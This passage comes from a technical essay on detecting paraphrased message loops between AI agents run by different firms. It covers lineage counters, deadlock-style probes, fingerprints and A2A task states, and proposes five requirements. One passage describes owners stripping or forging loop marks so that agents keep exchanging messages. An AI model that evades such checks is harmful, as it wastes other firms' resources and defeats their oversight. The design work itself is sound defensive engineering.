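An owner can still notice repetition in their own agent's messages. For example, the buyer's agent wrote both R4 and R7, which mean nearly the same thing. Every agent in a ring writes once per cycle, so a detector that compares all of an agent's outgoing messages can find the repetition without identifying the ring. Like any search for repeated meaning, it fails if the messages drift or escalate.

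Any of the three owners can also break the ring by stopping its agent, but none can tell from its own mail whether the other two are repeating themselves or have separate reasons to write.

### Marks that travel with the messages

One way to find the ring is to give each message a lineage identifier, which records what caused the message and carries over to any message it triggers. Competing web infrastructure operators already pass such identifiers to each other.

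A content delivery network (CDN) is a group of servers that stands between a website and its visitors. If a website uses several CDNs, a configuration error can make the CDNs forward a request in a circle. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) defines a header called CDN-Loop to detect this. Each CDN adds its own name to the header before forwarding a request. If a request arrives at a CDN with that CDN's name already in the header, the request has passed through it before.

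In the ring, R1 would list the buyer, R2 would list the buyer and the supplier, and R3 would list all three. When R3 arrived, the buyer's software would find the buyer's name in the list and detect that the chain had come back, even though it never received R2.

A web request that returns to the same CDN indicates an error, but a message that returns to the same agent may just be an answer. At R3, the agents in the ring are still doing useful work. In a two-party exchange, an agent's name would come back with the first reply, as qmail's Delivered-To line does. Agents would therefore need to count returns and allow a certain number.

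Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps such a count. It runs a customer's function (a short program) whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new message arriving in a queue. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, describes a function that is meant to move orders from one queue to another. Because of a mistake in its settings, it puts them back in the first queue, which triggers the function again.

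Lambda attaches a field called Lineage to each event. A typical value is 43e12f0f:5, where the first part identifies the function and the 5 means the same original event has run it five times. AWS's programming library increases the number whenever the function sends something on, whatever the output contains. After about 16 runs, Lambda blocks the next one and notifies the customer.

The buyer's agent would run first for R1 and then whenever an email from the carrier arrived, so Lambda's rule, with the same limit, would stop it at R48. But the rule would also stop the forty-clause negotiation at email 32 of 200. The low limit suits Lambda because a function that triggers itself is usually a mistake, and customers who design one to do so can turn the protection off.

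Lambda's documentation also covers functions that receive several messages at once, each with its own count. Lambda uses the highest count and drops the whole batch if that count is over the limit. Agents often face the same situation. An agent that reads ten emails at a heartbeat and writes one reply would need a rule for combining their counts. Using the highest count would be safe against loops, but one old thread could block a reply about nine new matters.

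Lambda can send blocked events to a separate queue for inspection. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* warns customers not to choose a queue that triggers the same function, because this creates another loop. Agent owners could make the same mistake by sending loop alarms to a mailbox that an agent answers.

### How a mark gets lost

Like Palme's counter, a mark works only if every participant passes it on. That condition fails even within AWS, where one company controls all the software. Lambda doesn't detect a loop if it passes through the database service DynamoDB or if the function uses an old version of the programming library. AWS therefore also recommends a billing alarm.

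Agents have more ways to lose the mark. The model writes the text of an email, not its headers, so the surrounding software has to copy the mark from the incoming message to the outgoing one. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) describes how agents lose traceparent, a web header that lets engineers follow one job through several services. If an agent hands work to another through a message queue, there is no web request to carry the header, and the monitoring software records two unrelated jobs. The header is also lost when an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, because MCP doesn't pass it on automatically.

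The mark can also disappear when an agent reads an email and answers in a chat channel, or when it writes "follow up on the checklist" in a file and acts on the note the next day. In both cases, the new message starts a new chain with a count of zero.

Even occasional losses matter if the limit is high. If each message keeps its mark with probability q, the average number of messages until n in a row have kept it is

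(1 − qⁿ) / ((1 − q) × qⁿ)

If q is 90%, a limit that needs 48 messages in a row would take about 1,560 messages to reach, while a limit of three cycles, which needs nine in a row, would take about 16. A low limit therefore still works when agents are somewhat careless, but it interrupts more useful exchanges.

Some owners have a reason to remove the mark. A supplier, for example, may not want it to show the buyer which carrier the supplier uses. Ludin and colleagues warn that CDN-Loop can also reveal which CDNs a website uses and how they work internally. Their standard allows pseudonyms, including random ones. Agents could use a different random pseudonym for each chain, so that only the agent that created it would recognise it. Pseudonyms wouldn't stop a sales agent's owner from deleting high counts so that other firms keep answering.

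An owner could also forge a mark. Any program can write a CDN-Loop header, so its contents aren't trustworthy. CDNs have to make sure that nobody can use the header to block legitimate traffic. Similarly, a competitor could send the supplier's agent emails with a false count of 100. Having a person check a high count from outside would be safer than stopping automatically.

If one member of the ring always removes the list of names, no member can use it to detect the loop. Suppose the supplier does this. The carrier then gets each email with no names, and the buyer gets it with only the carrier's name, so neither ever finds its own.

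### Probes that return to their sender

An owner that suspects a loop could send a special message and see whether it comes back, instead of marking every message. Database engineers developed this method for deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other forever. For example, one program has locked the order file and needs the stock file, while another has locked the stock file and needs the order file.

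In 1983, Chandy, Misra and Haas, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, showed how to find a deadlock when no computer has a complete view of who is waiting. Each computer has a controller that manages the programs on it. In the simpler version of their method, the search works as follows:

1. If program P has been waiting, its controller sends a short message called a probe to the program that P is waiting for.
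2. If that program is waiting too, its controller notes that P depends on it and forwards the probe to whatever it is waiting for. If the program is running, or the note already exists, the controller discards the probe.
3. If the probe gets back to P, every program on its path is waiting for the next one, so they are deadlocked.

Chandy and colleagues show that this method finds every deadlock and never reports a false one if messages arrive complete and in order. Each controller needs to store only one yes-or-no value for each program that may depend on its own.

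The original method can't find a semantic loop, because the agents in a loop aren't all waiting. At any moment, one of them is working or a message is on its way, and a probe that reaches a working program goes no further. Chandy and colleagues also discuss a program that waits for another program stuck in an endless calculation. They exclude this case because detecting it would require solving the halting problem, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

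The agents' owners could adapt the method so that probes follow triggers instead of waits. When R6 arrives, the buyer's software sends the carrier's software a probe to find what triggered it. The carrier's log lists R5 as the trigger, so the probe goes on to the supplier. The supplier's log lists R4, which came from the buyer, so the probe returns to where it started.

This shows only that the messages form a trigger loop, which may still be productive. The probe could also test for progress. Each owner's software would follow the chain back one message and discard the probe if that message had completed an item on that owner's list. The probe for R6 would then stop at the carrier, because R5 answered the carrier's question. If the ring continued in the same way, R8, R7 and R6 would complete no items, so the probe for R9 would pass back through them and return to the buyer. Its return would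 give an owner the evidence needed to meet the definition of a semantic loop, and each firm would have revealed only a yes or no and a neighbour's name.

This version is an untested extension of the 1983 method. It works only if all three firms support it and keep an honest record of what triggered each message. An agent that reads ten emails at once may not have a clear trigger to record. A scheduled prompt breaks the chain, as it does for a lineage identifier. The supplier's software would also have to report when it discards a probe, because otherwise the buyer couldn't tell whether the agents were making progress or a firm was ignoring probes.

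The software running each agent has to answer probes without calling the model, because an agent that received a probe as an ordinary email might treat it as conversation and write a polite reply.

### Shared fingerprints

Owners could also compare hashes of their messages, or fingerprints that tolerate small changes in the text. In anti-spam networks such as the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, mail servers report checksums of the emails they receive and find out how often other servers have reported the same ones. This method suits spam because many people receive almost the same text.

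A ring produces each email once, in new words. Messages 5 and 6 of the delivery-date example share no pairs of neighbouring words, so fingerprints based on such pairs would not match.

Embeddings would match, but sharing them reduces privacy. An embedding model gives the same text the same numbers every time, apart from rounding, so anyone who has an embedding and access to the model can test guesses about the text. Suppose a competitor knows that a firm's orders always follow the form "400 valves at €X on Y January". With 1,000 possible prices and 31 dates, a computer can try all 31,000 versions.

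The firms could share less information by reducing each embedding to a few bits. One method picks random flat surfaces through the centre of the space and records which side of each surface the embedding is on. Two embeddings at an angle of α degrees get the same bit with probability 1 − α/180. If the firms use 16 bits and allow up to three to differ, two messages with a cosine similarity of 0.96 match 95% of the time. Messages with a similarity of only 0.36 match 8% of the time, which would produce far too many false matches among thousands of emails from different firms. Using more bits would reduce the false matches but reveal more about each text.

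Sharing fingerprints would also add little, because an owner can already find a paraphrase loop in its own agent's outgoing mail. Of the three designs, this one has the least benefit relative to its drawbacks.

### What A2A provides

Unlike email, A2A gives agents a task with an end. In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client is the agent that sends requests and the server is the agent that answers them. The server can turn a request into a task, and it sets the task's state. "Input required" means the server needs an answer from the client. "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are final, and a task in one of these states accepts no more messages.

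In the delivery-date example, the supplier's agent would be the server. Its offer of 14 January would set the task to "input required", and the booking would set it to "completed". If the buyer's agent then sent message 5 to the same task, it would get an error instead of a reply.

But the buyer's agent can accidentally get around this. Related tasks share a context identifier, and a client may start a new task in an existing context. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* recommends this for follow-up requests, since a finished task can't restart. The checklist in message 7 could become a new task, and the review of its steps another. Each would end properly, and the loop would continue as a series of completed tasks.

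A server could limit the number of tasks in each context, but this wouldn't stop a client that leaves out the context identifier and gets a new one. It also wouldn't stop the ring, because nothing requires the supplier's agent to use the buyer's identifier when it contacts the carrier.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the eight fields of an A2A message. They include identifiers for the message, the context and the task, but no hop count or label for automatic senders. The role field marks everything from the client as coming from the "user", so it doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the message. The card that describes an agent can name the organisation behind the agent and include a digital signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the card, but it has no field for a contact person.

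Owners could add what is missing, since messages have room for extra data. A server can also declare an extension mandatory and reject clients that don't support it. A supplier could require a counter this way, but it would turn away customers whose agents lack the extension. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that records the steps an agent took, including its calls to other agents. If an agent it calls also supports the extension, that agent's record can become part of the caller's. That could reveal a ring, but each firm would also see much of the others' work.

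A lineage identifier might not need an extension. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends passing the traceparent header from one agent to the next. The header identifies a chain of requests but doesn't count them, so an owner would have to count how often the same identifier came back.

The specification also recommends rate limits and monitoring for unusual patterns such as rapid task creation. Neither is likely to catch an exchange as slow as the one between Ash and Flux.

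Adding rules to A2A helps only if firms follow them, and many don't yet follow the basic ones. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an agent card, but a client built to the standard can read the cards of only ten.

The closest tool to a loop detector for A2A is in Microsoft's tutorial *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention*. An owner can install it without the other side's cooperation. It checks incoming requests and ends any conversation it classifies as a feedback loop. The example settings use a 60-second window and a limit of five retries. In the tutorial's test, one agent sends another six demands to try harder that differ only in the attempt number, so the test doesn't show whether the tool would recognise a reworded demand. With a 60-second window, the tool would also miss slow exchanges.

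It is unclear whether anyone has deployed a detector for paraphrased loops between agents with different owners.

### Five requirements

Together, these designs suggest which measures owners would need. The table shows what each one does and how much of it still works if only one side adopts it.

| Requirement | What it catches | If only one side complies |
|---|---|---|
| A label for automatic senders | No loop by itself, but the recipient can apply stricter rules | The other side can recognise the agent, but not the reverse |
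| A counter for the conversation | Every form, but only once the limit is reached | Works between two agents, fails in a ring |
| A progress check against the owner's own task | Paraphrase loops, drift, goal shift and escalation, if the task has clear items | Works between two agents and in a ring |
| A "closed, do not reply" signal | Thanks, goodbyes and other replies to a finished task | Works if the sender's software also holds back later messages |
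| A human contact | No loop by itself, but it makes a wrong stop less costly | Only the complying firm can be reached |

The label would resemble Auto-Submitted, but without the rule that automatic programs must not answer each other. It would let the supplier's agent negotiate with the buyer's agent as usual but skip the courtesies a human customer might expect.

An owner can keep the counter in its own records, filed by correspondent and task, where the other side can't delete it. A ring also needs a number that travels with the messages, like Palme's counter, because the buyer never receives a reply from the firm it writes to. If the two numbers differ, the software could use the higher one to decide when to ask a person. Only a new instruction from an owner should reset the count. For example, an order for another 200 valves should reset it, but a scheduled reminder about the checklist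 shouldn't.

The progress check is the task record from the previous section, limited to what one owner can know. In the penalty dispute, the buyer's software can detect that its own item, an agreed penalty, has stayed open for ten emails, even without access to the supplier's limits. It can then stop the buyer's agent from making another demand.

The "closed" signal has to go from software to software. After message 4, the buyer's list is empty, so the buyer's software sends the signal instead of message 5. The supplier's software records the signal without calling its model. If the supplier's software doesn't support the signal, the supplier's agent may treat it as an ordinary email and reply with thanks. The buyer's software then holds that reply without calling its model, and the exchange ends with one unnecessary email.

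As with a mute function, holding back every message could hide a change to the delivery date. The signal therefore needs an exception for messages that change a date, cancel an order or start new business. The software can't fully rely on the sender's label, since an agent might label the checklist as new business. It could let through the first message sent under the exception and send any later ones to a person.

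That person needs someone to ask at the other firm. With a phone number or monitored mailbox, they can find out whether the supplier really wants a checklist, which they can't learn from the transcript or a similarity score. A human needs to handle the mailbox, because if an agent does, the question may become part of the loop.

Suppose only the buyer in the ring complies, and its task record includes arranging for someone to receive the valves. R4 completes that item. When R6 arrives with another question about it, no item on the record is open, so the buyer's software holds the email for an employee and the ring stops. The buyer ends the ring without knowing it exists and without help from the supplier or the carrier.

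The carrier's agent may still have a scheduled task to send a reminder every morning. Those emails cost the buyer almost nothing, because its software doesn't call the model to read them, but the carrier pays to write each one until someone at either firm calls the other.
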